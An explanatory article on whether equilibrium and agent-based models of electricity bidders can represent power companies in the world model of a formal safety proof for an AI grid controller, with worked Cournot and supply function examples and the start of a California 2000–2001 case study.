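# Whether equilibrium and agent-based market models can represent electricity bidders in a verifiable grid world model

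## What would a safety proof for a power grid have to assume about the companies that bid into it?

An electricity grid works only while the power going into it matches the power coming out, so a system operator balances the two minute by minute. In Britain, most of Europe and much of North America, companies separate from the operator own the power stations and choose how much electricity to offer and at what price. Economists have two main families of models for these choices. Equilibrium models calculate what each company would offer if every company made its most profitable offer given what the others offer. Agent-based models simulate many rounds of a market in which artificial bidders follow rules or learn from their profits.

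Equilibrium and agent-based market models have a possible new use in AI safety research. Some researchers want AI systems to take over part of the work of balancing a grid, and want a mathematical proof beforehand that the AI will not cause a blackout. Such a proof applies to a description of the grid, which must include the companies that bid into it. If the description gets their behavior wrong, even a valid proof does not rule out a blackout. It therefore matters how well the models have matched real bidding. The hardest test on record is California's crisis of 2000–2001, with its price spikes and rolling blackouts.

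### A proof is relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the general scheme. It argues that ordinary testing can find failures but cannot show that none are left. For example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without incident, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. If those drivers learn to cut in on autonomous cars, the estimate no longer holds. Power companies could likewise change how they bid once they face an AI dispatcher, and they have millions of pounds at stake in finding out what it will let them do.

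One of the scheme's three parts is the *safety specification*, a precise statement of what must not happen. For a grid, Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, suggests rules such as never letting voltage fall below a set level, or always keeping a set number of minutes of backup power. Where bidders are concerned, the most important specification is that demand must not exceed available supply.

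The *world model* is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings, detailed enough to work out the consequences of anything the AI does. Without one, a proof can only cover the relation between the AI's inputs and its outputs. This is not enough to show that the AI is safe, because any harm from an instruction to a power station comes from its later effects, such as a hospital losing power.

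The *verifier* is the procedure that proves the AI system meets the specification, given the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. Ideally it also produces a certificate that a small, trusted program can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues add a demand that turns out to be awkward for markets. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of allowing too much to happen. They rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

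- Level 0: there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can see inside.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models with probabilities, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models that humans have proposed, for instance in the scientific literature.
- Level 3: causal models with probabilities that human experts have audited in full.
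- Level 4: models that come with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model again, this time because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A grid's wires, transformers and turbines are candidates for the upper half of this list, but the bidding companies are not, because no one is going to derive their behavior from the laws of physics. An equilibrium model with its equations written out might reach Level 3 if experts audited it and found it sound. A simulator whose bidders are neural networks looks more like Level 1.

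Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this difficulty for people in general. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose using *nondeterminism* in the sense used in automata theory. The world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may themselves involve chance, but doesn't assign probabilities to the behaviours in the set. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviours. The paper also allows a single system to combine different levels of rigour, such as a rigorous model of the sensors and a weaker one of the social world around them.

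A safety proof cannot simply assign probabilities to the companies' behaviours. Dalrymple (2024) notes in *Safeguarded AI* that some spaces of possibilities do not come with a probability measure, or even a natural starting point for choosing one. Bidding strategies are a fair example, because nobody has a defensible figure for the chance that a company will adopt a strategy next winter that no company has tried before.

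A model that is rarely wrong in any one time step can also give only a weak guarantee over a year. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step. A policy that meets the specification in the model for n steps then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With half-hour steps over one year, n is 17,520. The guaranteed probability is then about 17% if ε is one in ten thousand, and about 98% if ε is one in a million. The true probability may be higher, because many errors about bidders would do no harm, but a certificate can guarantee only the lower bound.

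### Grid balancing in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Grids entered this discussion mainly through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder whose Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. In the 2024 programme thesis, David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, listed balancing electricity grids first among the possible demonstrations and included real-time power dispatch among the tasks under consideration. He also set conditions for a suitable application: scientists should already broadly understand the phenomenon, people should be able to measure it in enough detail, and small initial differences should not swamp any prediction. The physical side of a grid easily meets these conditions, but it is much less obvious that the bidding does.

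The economic case for the idea is that an AI system with better foresight could run the grid with smaller reserves. Operators keep some power stations running below full output, as "spinning reserves", so that they can make up a sudden shortfall. Dalrymple argues that operators hold so much backup because they lack a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout, and puts the British bill for balancing at over £3 billion a year. But the reserves also absorb the effects of unexpected behaviour by the companies, so cutting them would make the proof depend more on its assumptions about bidders.

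The programme has since changed focus. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview from ARIA, Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than the plan allowed for. ARIA dropped the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme and widened its toolkit beyond the control of physical systems. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). It still includes energy grid balancing among the domains that could benefit, and lists energy-system dispatch in an appendix, but its first focus is cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

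As of late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still listed grid balancing as a possible demonstration, but the £22 million in new funding was going to eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA had dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems. It was letting existing projects run to their scheduled end and considering extensions for a few. Ammann leaves open whether another applications call will follow in 2027.

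One of those existing projects, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, dealt directly with power grids. Led by Thomas Morstyn with Jakob Foerster, it was scheduled to run from February 2025 to May 2026 and focused on the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect over the next decade. A central dispatcher cannot feasibly schedule each one, so the team turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many small AI controllers learn by trial and error to act together. According to the team, the obstacle to industrial use was the lack of safety guarantees. The project set out to build test problems, a software platform and a statement of what ARIA's approach would need from the power industry's side. PSAL's *ARIA SAGEflex* page, from Morstyn's Power Systems Architecture Lab, lists two results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers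 of devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping their own power use. This work concerns equipment that the AI coordinates, and the project's stated objectives did not include the separate problem of a rival company that gains when the grid is short of power.

### How a wholesale market turns offers into a price

In a typical wholesale market each company sends in a *bid curve* for every hour or half-hour of the coming day: a schedule of how many megawatts it will supply at each price. The market operator sorts all the offers from cheapest to dearest and accepts them in that order until they cover demand. The last offer it needs sets the price, and every accepted supplier receives that one price, including those who would have settled for less. (Real markets add complications. Prices may differ from place to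 place, and some balancing markets pay each supplier its own offer.)

A small supplier's offer in such a market hardly moves the price, so its best plan is to offer everything at *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour. It may miss profitable sales if it asks for more, or run at a loss if it asks for less. Economists call suppliers that take the price as given the *competitive fringe*. Large companies are harder to model because their offers can move the price.

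In an invented market, demand in one hour is 900 megawatts (MW) and capacity is 1,100 MW. One large company owns all the gas plants, and many small firms own the rest.

| Plants | Capacity (MW) | Marginal cost (£/MWh) | Output if all offer at cost (MW) | Output if the large company withholds 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms (small firms) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Newer gas (large company) | 300 | 50 | 300 | 300 |
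| Older gas (large company) | 200 | 70 | 100 | 50 |
| Diesel (small firms) | 100 | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| Clearing price (£/MWh) | | | 70 | 150 |
| Spare capacity on offer (MW) | | | 200 | 50 |

If everyone offers at cost, the older gas plant is the last one needed and the price is £70. The large company makes £20 on each of 300 megawatt-hours from its newer plant and nothing on the older one, for a profit of £6,000 for the hour. If it keeps 150 MW of the older plant off the market, the diesel generators have to run, the price rises to £150, and the company's profit rises to £34,000 although it sells less. This is *withholding*, which means offering less capacity than would be profitable at the going price, or pricing it so high that nobody uses it.

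The company has this power because of its *residual demand*, the demand left for it at each price after everyone else has sold what they offer. Below £150 that is 400 MW. Above £150 the diesel generators also sell, so it falls to 300 MW, but no further, because the small firms have nothing more to sell. Without price caps and regulators, the company could charge almost any price for those last 300 MW.

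A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. If every company here offers at cost, the result is not an equilibrium, because the large company would be £28,000 an hour better off changing its offer. Equilibrium models solve for a set of offers that no company can gain by changing alone.

Whether withholding is profitable can depend on what the company has already sold. Suppose the large company has sold 400 MW for this hour under *forward contracts*, at a fixed £70. If it offers at cost, it still earns £6,000. If it withholds, it generates only 350 MW, has to buy the other 50 MW it owes at £150, and earns £2,000. Withholding now leaves it £4,000 worse off, although the plants, costs and demand haven't changed. Companies usually keep their contract positions confidential, so an outside modeller may not know whether withholding would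 be profitable.

### From a commercial choice to a physical shortage

So far the large company has only moved money around. Suppose the wind then drops and 150 MW of wind power disappears within the hour. If all capacity had been offered, the operator would have 200 MW to spare and could cover the loss. With the company withholding capacity, the operator has only 50 MW to spare and is 100 MW short. Unless the idle gas plant can start in time, the operator has to cut customers off. Real operators buy reserve in advance for such moments, but when offers fall short of ordinary demand, they have to use their reserve to meet it and then have none left for the next surprise.

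How a company withholds capacity matters a great deal here. If it leaves its 150 MW in the market at £500 per megawatt-hour, the diesel generators still set the price at £150, as before. When the wind drops, the operator can call on the expensive gas, provided the plant is warm enough to respond, and everybody keeps their power at a high price. If the company has instead declared the plant out of service, or let it go cold, the operator may have nothing to call on at any price. Operators depend on the companies for some of this information. The Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, notes in its account of balancing that generators forecast their own output and their own upper and lower limits. The world model therefore also has to represent accurately what a company declares about its plant.

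The danger may not show up in prices at all. Suppose the company withholds only 90 MW by declaring part of the older plant out of service. The rest of that plant still covers demand, so the price stays at £70. But spare capacity falls from 200 MW to 110 MW, and the same drop in the wind now leaves the grid 40 MW short. A model of bidders that failed to predict this withholding would still score perfectly on price, whereas one that failed to predict the £500 offer would score badly even though that offer caused no blackout.

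Average prices are also a poor guide because they can hide errors in the few hours when supply is tight. In most of the 8,760 hours in a year, there is so much spare capacity that a large error about what companies will offer does no harm. A model could be exact in 8,750 of those hours and overestimate the capacity offered by 150 MW in the other ten. Its average price over the year might be very accurate, but the model would be useless for a proof that demand never exceeds supply. There is little reason to expect the errors to be spread evenly, because withholding capacity is most profitable when rivals have little left to fill the gap, and those are the same hours when the grid has the least to spare.

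### What the proof needs from the companies

There are broadly two ways to write the companies into the world model. Call the AI controller π, and let b stand for everything the companies offer and declare. The first way uses a behavioural model, a rule that says what the companies will do, to pick out one prediction b* (or a probability distribution over predictions). The verifier then shows that

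P(shortage | π, b*) ≤ p,

where p is the risk that society has agreed to accept. The second way uses nondeterminism. It names a set B of possible behaviour and requires that

P(shortage | π, b) ≤ p for every b in B.

Assuming a prediction of what the companies will do makes the proof easier, but it doesn't guarantee safety if they do something else. Assuming only that their actions fall within a set B is safer, and a larger set is safer still, but B soon becomes so large that no controller can pass. If B contains everything the large company is able to do, it includes offering nothing, which leaves 600 MW of supply against 900 MW of demand, and no controller can meet that demand. A Level 5 treatment of bidders, which assumes nothing about them, therefore fails in any market that can't meet demand without some company. The proof has to rule out some of what the companies could do, and someone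 has to justify ruling it out. How to draw up such a set is a separate subject.

The proof can assume much less than a full forecast of bids. In the invented market, the grid needs 450 MW from the large company, at any price, to survive the loss of 150 MW of wind, provided that the plants can respond in time. The company's profits, contracts and bid curve matter to the proof only through their effect on that quantity.

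## How do Cournot and supply function models predict bids?

A safety proof depends on how many megawatts the large companies will offer in a tight hour. Economists usually predict this with one of two equilibrium models. In the *Cournot model*, each company chooses a quantity and takes its rivals' quantities as fixed. In a *supply function equilibrium* (SFE), each company chooses a whole bid curve and takes its rivals' curves as fixed. In the invented market below, one model gives a price of $83 and the other gives $155.

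Five equal companies each own 2,400 MW of plant. Their marginal cost at an output of q megawatts is 30 + 0.02q dollars per megawatt-hour, so the first megawatt costs $30 and the last $78. At a price of p, the five together face a residual demand of 12,000 − 20p megawatts. The slope of residual demand is 20, meaning that each $1 increase in price reduces the group's sales by 20 MW, because some customers use less and the fringe and the importers sell more. If all five companies offered at marginal cost, the price would be about $72 and each would produce 2,111 MW.

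### Choosing a quantity

A Cournot company assumes that its rivals won't change their output in response to its own. To sell one more megawatt, it therefore has to accept a price low enough to attract one more megawatt of demand. If the slope of residual demand is m megawatts per dollar, the price has to fall by 1/m dollars.

Suppose the company produces q and has already sold F of it under forward contracts. The income from those contracts is fixed, so it can be left out of the calculation, as Willems, Rumiantseva and Weigt do in *Cournot versus Supply Functions*. What remains of the company's profit is

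p × (q − F) − C(q),

where C(q) is the cost of producing q. One more megawatt brings in p and costs C′(q), the marginal cost. It also takes 1/m dollars off the price of each of the q − F megawatts that the company has not yet sold. The company stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

p − C′(q) = (q − F) / m.

A company's mark-up over marginal cost is its uncontracted output divided by the slope of residual demand. A company that has sold its whole output forward has no mark-up. One that has sold more forward than it generates wants a low price, because it has to buy the difference.

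With no contracts and a slope of 20, the condition becomes p = 30 + 0.07q. Sharing residual demand equally among the five companies gives p = 600 − 0.25q. The two lines meet at 1,781 MW per company and a price of about $155. Marginal cost at that output is only $66, so the mark-up is $89, which is 1,781 divided by 20. If each company has sold 1,500 MW forward, the same calculation gives 2,016 MW per company and a price of about $96. Contract cover of this size is not unusual. In *The supply function equilibrium and its policy implications for wholesale electricity auctions*, Holmberg and Newbery (2010) put it at 80–100% of output in most real markets.

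Modellers often can't solve a realistic market by hand, so they look for the equilibrium by repeated best response. They start from any set of quantities, work out each company's most profitable quantity given what the others produce, and repeat until no company can increase its profit by changing its own quantity. In this market, with no contracts, a company's best response is 4,750 MW minus five-twelfths of the other four companies' total output, limited to between zero and 2,400 MW. If the companies adjust one at a time, two rounds starting from the competitive outcome bring all five within about 135 MW of their equilibrium quantities, and further rounds close the gap.

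If all five companies revise their output at once, they never reach the equilibrium. Each company cuts its output from 2,111 MW to 1,231 MW, raises it to 2,400 MW because the others are producing so little, and then alternates between 750 MW and 2,400 MW forever. The price swings between zero and about $412. The equilibrium is the same in both procedures, since 1,781 MW is the only output at which none of the five would want to change, but the equilibrium condition doesn't determine whether real companies would reach it.

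Newbery (2008), in *Analytic Solutions for Supply Function Equilibria*, likewise argues that for bid curves, behaviour away from equilibrium is sensitive to how fast companies respond and what they adjust. Companies in a real power market also don't know one another's contract positions, and according to Newbery, the learning models that apply to such cases give somewhat pessimistic results about convergence.

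### Choosing a whole curve

Power companies submit bid curves before they know what demand will be. Klemperer and Meyer (1989), in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, modeled this kind of choice, although not specifically for electricity. A company facing uncertain demand does better with a curve than with a fixed price or quantity, because the curve can suit each level of demand.

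Suppose there are n identical companies, and demand is D(p) plus a random shock ε that adds the same number of megawatts at every price. If each of the other companies offers the curve S(p), then the residual demand left for the last one is

R(p) = D(p) + ε − (n − 1)S(p).

Its profit at price p is pR(p) − C(R(p)). For each value of the shock, it wants the price at which a small change would gain it nothing:

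R(p) + [p − C′(R)] × R′(p) = 0.

In a symmetric equilibrium the company sells the same amount as each rival, so R(p) equals S(p). The slope R′(p) is D′(p) − (n − 1)S′(p). The shock does not appear in the slope, because it moves the demand curve sideways without tilting it. Substituting and rearranging gives Klemperer and Meyer's condition:

S′(p) = [S / (p − C′(S)) + D′(p)] / (n − 1).

Because ε has dropped out, the same curve is the best reply at every level of demand, so the company does not need to know how likely each level is.

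In an SFE, a company's mark-up is its output divided by (n − 1)S′(p) − D′(p), the slope of its residual demand when its rivals respond to price. Cournot rivals do not respond, so S′(p) is zero and only the slope of demand is left. In the five-company market, a Cournot company therefore loses 20 MW of sales for each dollar it raises the price, while an SFE company loses more because its four rivals also offer more as the price rises.

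The easiest solution to find is a straight line, S(p) = β(p − 30). Substituting it into the condition with D′(p) = −20 gives 0.08β² − 2.6β − 20 = 0, whose positive root is about 38.9. Newbery's general formula for straight-line solutions gives the same figure. Each company therefore offers 38.9 MW more for each $1 rise in price, and faces a residual demand with a slope of 4 × 38.9 + 20, or about 176 MW per dollar. The mark-up falls to $12 and the price to about $83. Repeated best response converges quickly here if the companies use only straight lines. When they start from marginal-cost offers, with a slope of 50, and all update at the same time, their slopes in the next three rounds are 40.7, 39.3 and 39.0.

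Newbery shows that contracts enter the SFE as before, with S − F in place of S. If each company has sold 1,500 MW forward, the straight-line price falls from $83 to about $75.

| Model | Price ($/MWh) | Output of the five (MW) | Output lost compared with marginal-cost offers (MW) | Capacity idle although profitable at that price (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers at marginal cost | 72 | 10,556 | 0 | 0 |
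| Straight-line SFE | 83 | 10,338 | 218 | 1,662 |
| Cournot, 1,500 MW contracted per company | 96 | 10,078 | 477 | 1,922 |
| Cournot, no contracts | 155 | 8,906 | 1,649 | 3,094 |

The last two columns are both reasonable measures of how much the companies hold back, but they differ a good deal. To estimate the damage from market power, economists usually compare output with the competitive outcome. The final column shows withholding as defined in section 1, because a company that took the price as given would run everything it owned at any price above $78.

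### One condition, many curves

Klemperer and Meyer's condition fixes the slope of the supply curve at each point but not where the curve starts, so many curves can satisfy it.

The valid supply functions lie between two boundaries. At one, the price approaches marginal cost, the term S/(p − C′(S)) grows without limit, and the company offers any amount for a tiny rise in price, which is the competitive outcome. At the other, S′(p) is zero, so the company offers a fixed quantity and the condition becomes the Cournot condition. Beyond that boundary, the company would offer less at a higher price, which electricity markets do not allow. In the five-company market, if residual demand never rises above 12,000 − 20p, the equilibrium price can be anywhere from $72 to $155.

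Holmberg and Newbery explain that such different outcomes can all be stable because a company's best reply is to bid much as its rivals do. If rivals would offer much more electricity for a small rise in price, a company that raised its own offer price would lose most of its sales, so it does best to offer much more for a small rise too. If rivals' offers barely respond to price, the company can charge a large mark-up, and its own offers will barely respond to price either.

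The width of the range depends heavily on the number of companies. Green and Newbery (1992), in *Competition in the British Electricity Spot Market*, applied the model to England and Wales, where two companies dominated the newly privatised market. They found high mark-ups and calculated that splitting the generators into five companies would lower them. The range of possible curves is also far narrower with five companies than with two.

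Several features of a market can narrow the range further or pick out a single curve:

- **The range of demand.** If demand could rise without limit and capacity never ran out, only the straight line would survive. Any other curve, followed to a high enough price, runs into one of the two boundaries. Even this simple case has had a tangled history. *Resolving the friction between Turnbull's (1983) and Klemperer-Meyer's (1989) Nash equilibria* (2026) traces a conflicting result to a mathematical error in the older paper, and confirms Klemperer and Meyer's straight line.
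- **Capacity limits.** If there is some chance, however small, that demand will use up the capacity of every company but one, a single equilibrium remains. When no price cap gets in the way, it is the curve that reaches full capacity exactly on the Cournot boundary. For the five companies that point is 2,400 MW at $198. Following the condition back down from there gives a price of about $99 in the hour under study.
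- **Price caps.** If the same market has a cap of $100, the curve has to reach full capacity at the cap instead, and the price in this hour is about $86.

A modeller could therefore defend $83, $86 or $99 for the same hour with the same costs and demand. The choice depends on a price cap that is not binding at the time and on extreme levels of demand that may not occur all year. If the companies ignore those extremes as too unlikely to matter, much of the earlier range of prices becomes possible again. Holmberg and Newbery point out that a company loses no money by changing parts of its bid curve that will certainly not set the price, so it can use them to threaten a rival that undercuts it.

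As spare capacity shrinks, the lowest-priced equilibria disappear first. Genc (2010), in *Equilibrium Predictions in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, reviews work on *pivotal* suppliers, companies without which the market can't meet demand even if all their rivals produce at full capacity. When rivals have little left to sell, a pivotal company may earn more by pushing the price to the cap than by keeping to a low-priced supply curve, in which case that curve is not an equilibrium. This makes it harder to justify assuming competitive offers in the hours that matter most for a blackout.

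Real companies also differ in size. Holmberg and Newbery report a calculation for the Norwegian market with 153 hydroelectric producers of unequal capacity. The small producers, which have little influence on the price, offer with lower mark-ups and run out of capacity sooner, so fewer companies are left to compete as demand rises. Compared with a market of eight equal companies that has about the same concentration on the usual index, the Norwegian market is more competitive when demand is low and less competitive when it is high. Treating unequal companies as equal could therefore overstate competition when supply is tight. The unequal case is also harder to compute because its solutions are very sensitive to the starting values.

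### Real bids come in steps

All of this assumes that companies submit smooth curves. In most markets they submit steps, each offering a set number of megawatts at a single price. Von der Fehr and Harbord (1993) argued in *Spot Market Competition in the UK Electricity Industry* that the steps change the result completely, and they later developed the objection further with Natalia Fabra.

If two companies offer a block of power at the same price, either can cut its price by a penny and sell its whole block ahead of the other, gaining many sales for almost no loss in price. If they offer smooth rising curves instead, a tiny price cut wins only a tiny amount of extra output. In *Modeling Electricity Auctions*, Fabra, von der Fehr and Harbord (2002) add that making the blocks smaller does not remove this difference, because a company can always undercut by an amount that is small relative to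 the block. They conclude that economists cannot defend the smooth model as an approximation to a market with many small blocks.

Fabra, von der Fehr and Harbord (2004) show in *Designing Electricity Auctions* how different the predictions can be. In their basic model, two companies know what demand will be, and each names one price for its whole capacity. Suppose each owns 600 MW, both have zero marginal cost, and the price cap is $1,000. At a demand of 600 MW, either company could serve the whole market, so they undercut each other down to a price of zero. At 601 MW, neither can serve it alone. One company offers at the cap and sells the one megawatt left over, while the other offers low enough that the first would not gain by undercutting it. Both receive $1,000. The extra megawatt of demand raises the price from zero to the cap, whereas in an SFE the price would climb gradually.

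Bids are harder to predict when an offer has to stand for many hours. If demand varies enough over that time, and at least one company is pivotal when demand is highest, there may be no *pure* equilibrium, in which each company settles on a definite offer. A company profits from undercutting its rival when demand is low and from bidding at the cap when demand is high, so at any pair of prices at least one company would gain by changing its offer. The only equilibrium may then be a *mixed* one, in which the companies choose their prices at random according to calculated probabilities, so the model can give a verifier at most a distribution of bids.

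Holmberg, Newbery and Ralph (2008), in *Supply Function Equilibria*, answered that this depends on whether the steps in price or the steps in quantity are coarser. Suppose prices must be whole dollars, while companies can divide their output as finely as they like. A company can then spread its output thinly over many price levels. Cutting the price of one thin slice by a dollar wins few extra sales, and if that slice sets the market price, the company loses a dollar per unit on everything else it sells. Undercutting is no longer profitable, so a pure equilibrium can exist. In the published version, Holmberg and colleagues (2013) prove that the stepped equilibrium approaches the smooth SFE as the number of steps grows, provided that quantities vary continuously, prices come from a finite set, and the probability density of the demand shock is not too steep.

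The two results are consistent because they assume different market rules, but it is less clear which one fits a real market. Holmberg and Newbery list the rules of several markets as they stood in 2010. Britain's balancing market allowed price increments of a penny and quantity increments of 0.001 MWh, which are fine enough for any of the theorems, but it allowed only five steps per generating unit. PJM, the large market in the eastern United States, allowed ten. A company with a 500 MW unit and five steps has to offer blocks of 100 MW on average, and undercutting by one cent looks attractive again for blocks that size. The reply shows that the smooth model can hold in principle, but not that the approximation is close in a market with so few steps. Proving that would require a bound on the error.

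Since 2001, Britain's balancing market has paid each supplier its own offer price instead of one market price. A company that offers a low price is paid less, so every company tries to guess the highest price that the operator will accept. The best offer therefore depends on the probabilities of different levels of demand, which do not appear in the SFE condition for a single market price. Where marginal cost is flat, a pure equilibrium exists only if the probability that demand stops at a given level, given that it has reached that level, falls as demand rises. For a normal distribution, this probability rises. Holmberg and Newbery note that imbalances on the British system are approximately normal and that plant costs come in roughly flat steps, so they expect companies in such a market to choose their offers at least partly at random. The smooth SFE is therefore a doubtful model of the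 British system, which was the subject of Dalrymple's economic case for AI balancing.

### Getting the price right and the megawatts wrong

Even if one of the models is right about how companies behave, it still needs inputs, and the slope of residual demand is one of the hardest to estimate. Willems and colleagues modelled Germany in January and February 2006 using two values for the competitive fringe's contribution to that slope. They used about 95 MW per euro to fit average conditions, and zero to reflect the view that small suppliers are already producing at full capacity at peak times.

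In the five-company market, halving the slope alone from 20 to 10 raises the Cournot price from $155 to $256. The output lost relative to marginal-cost offers rises much less, from 1,649 to 1,815 MW. The capacity idle at the going price falls from 3,094 to 2,565 MW, because residual demand is now higher at every price and the companies sell more. The contrast between the changes in price and lost output does not come from that extra demand. If the demand line instead pivots around the competitive outcome, so that the competitive price stays at $72, the Cournot price is still $242 and the lost output 1,703 MW. The straight-line SFE price rises only from $83 to $88, because most of the slope that each company faces comes from its rivals' curves.

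So a Cournot modeller who uses 20 when the true value is 10 underestimates output by about 6%, while the true price is 66% above the forecast. Someone judging the model by its prices would reject it, even though its output forecast was fairly close. The output error still matters, because 529 MW is about as much as a large gas plant produces, and the operator may not have that much to spare when supply is tight.

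The opposite failure, in which different assumptions lead both models to the same prediction, is more dangerous. If each Cournot company has 1,832 MW of forward contracts, the model produces a price of $83 and an output of 10,338 MW, exactly the same as the straight-line SFE with no contracts. An outsider who did not know the contract positions could not tell from that hour's price and output which model was right. Similarly, when Willems and colleagues adjusted contract cover and other assumptions to fit German prices, the best version of each model explained almost the same share of the variation.

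Suppose 1,000 MW of wind power disappears after the companies submit their offers. On the SFE curves, the five companies have offered all 12,000 MW of their capacity at prices up to $92, so the operator can buy the missing 1,000 MW at about $88 if the plants are warm enough to respond. Taken literally, the Cournot model has the companies offer only 10,338 MW, so the operator has to use reserves or cut customers off.

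Economists generally use the quantity chosen in a Cournot model as a stand-in for the result of bidding, and few would take it literally in this way. The model does not describe the price or availability of the remaining capacity. That simplification is sensible for studying mergers or average prices, but in a proof about shortages, the 1,662 MW left undescribed may determine whether there is a blackout.

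SFE models do describe that capacity, but their assumptions determine whether it is offered. Holmberg and Newbery observe that with a high price cap, a company always does better to offer a megawatt at the cap than to withhold it, at least in a static equilibrium. On that reasoning, scarcity can make electricity very expensive, but working power stations are still offered to the market. A verifier that assumed this would rule out the most dangerous form of withholding, in which a company keeps working capacity off the market entirely.

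### What both models leave out

Cournot and supply function models both assume that companies have already worked out their best offers. Holmberg and Newbery accept that this may take a while in practice, and that it happens faster in markets that publish the offer curves. Until then, companies may still be experimenting, which can leave the operator short just as a settled strategy can.

Static Cournot and supply function models leave out tacit collusion, which depends on repeated interaction. The same few companies meet in the market every day, and each can see that an aggressive offer today may bring an aggressive reply tomorrow, so they may keep prices up without ever agreeing to do so. Publishing offers makes this collusion easier, because the information that helps a company find its best reply also helps it check whether its rivals are keeping to a tacit understanding. Holmberg and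 Newbery suggest giving individual offers to the regulator at once and to everyone else after a delay of perhaps a year.

**Start-up costs.** Marginal cost rises smoothly in these models, but a real thermal plant costs money to start and takes time to reach full output. An owner may run a plant at a loss overnight to avoid restarting it in the morning. Models that ignore this overestimate night-time prices, as Willems and colleagues note of their own model. For a safety proof, start-up time matters more than start-up cost, because a cold plant may not start in time to help in a sudden shortage. Cournot models are easier than supply function models to extend with start-up costs, ramping limits and transmission constraints, which is one of the main reasons modellers keep using them.

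Both profit formulas count every sale as income, even if the buyer never pays. Electricity retailers have thin margins, and sudden wholesale price increases have bankrupted some of them in Britain, Texas and California. A generator that doubts it will be paid has a good reason to stop selling, and raising the price doesn't help if the buyer can't pay the higher price.

**False outage reports.** Both models treat a company's capacity as fixed and known to everyone. In real markets the company reports its own capacity, and it can profit by understating it. In the 1990s, the wholesale market of England and Wales paid generators extra when spare capacity was low. A company could raise those payments by declaring some of its own plant unavailable, so offering all its capacity was not always the most profitable choice. Newbery found that this was enough of a problem for the market to change its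 rules, after which withdrawing a plant did not affect the payment calculation for eight days.

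## What did these models predict for California, and what happened?

California's wholesale electricity market opened in April 1998, and its main exchange stopped trading in January 2001. Two economists published a Cournot forecast for the market before prices rose. Several others later used the records to check which model came closest to the prices California actually paid.

A forecast tests more than a model's assumption about how companies behave, because the forecaster also has to guess fuel prices, river flows, imports and demand. Someone fitting a model afterwards can look up most of these figures, which makes it easier to test the assumption about behaviour alone. But a grid operator deciding how much reserve to hold tomorrow has to guess them, as a forecaster does.

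### From opening to collapse

Before the market opened, three regulated utilities were the state's main producers. They sold most of their gas-fired plants to five companies (AES-Williams, Reliant, Duke, Southern and Dynegy), which each ended up with roughly 2,900 to 3,900 MW. The utilities still supplied households and businesses, and bought most of the power through the Power Exchange's day-ahead auction. The Independent System Operator ran the grid and a smaller real-time market. Most customers paid a frozen retail price, so they had no reason to use less when the wholesale price rose, and the utilities had to pay the difference.

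Puller reports in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* (2007) that the average wholesale price was $31 per megawatt-hour from 1998 to May 2000 and $141 in the summer and autumn of 2000. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak calculate in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002) that June-to-October wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in 1999 to $8.98 billion in 2000.

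| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1998 | The market opens, with a price cap of $250 |
| October 1999 | The cap rises to $750 |
| June 2000 | The average price reaches $120, up from $47 in May |
| July 2000 | The cap falls to $500 |
| August 2000 | The cap falls to $250, but the average price for the month is $166 |
| Late 2000 | The utilities run into financial crisis and begin to lose their creditworthiness |
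| January 2001 | The Power Exchange stops trading, a state agency takes over most of the utilities' buying, and rolling blackouts begin |
| March to May 2001 | More rolling blackouts follow, and Pacific Gas & Electric, the largest utility, files for bankruptcy |

### What the forecast said

Borenstein and Bushnell (1999), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Potential for Market Power*, simulated the deregulated market as a Cournot model with a competitive fringe. They used plant-level costs and planners' demand forecasts for 2001, and solved the model for six demand levels in each of four months. They found that the largest companies could have considerable market power when demand was high, mainly in the autumn and early winter, when hydroelectric output is lowest relative to demand.

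The exact price depended heavily on the *elasticity* of demand. An elasticity of 0.1 means that a 1% rise in price reduces consumption by about 0.1%. The results for the busiest hour in September come from the tables that Borenstein and Bushnell (1999) published in *Supplemental Materials*:

| Ownership of the gas plants | Demand elasticity | Competitive price ($/MWh) | Cournot price ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
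| Utilities keep them | 0.1 | 125 | 4,829 |
| Utilities keep them | 0.1, with a straight-line demand curve | 105 | 178 |
| Utilities keep them | 0.4 | 69 | 90 |
| Utilities keep them | 1.0 | 60 | 61 |
| One of the two largest utilities sells half, the other sells all | 0.1 | 125 | 428 |
| Utilities sell nearly all | 0.1 | 125 | 186 |

The first two rows differ only in the shape of the demand curve. Both curves start from the same elasticity, but if the curve is a straight line, customers cut back more and more sharply as the price rises, which makes very high prices unprofitable. Nobody had seen how Californians would respond to a price of $1,000, so the data could not show which shape was right.

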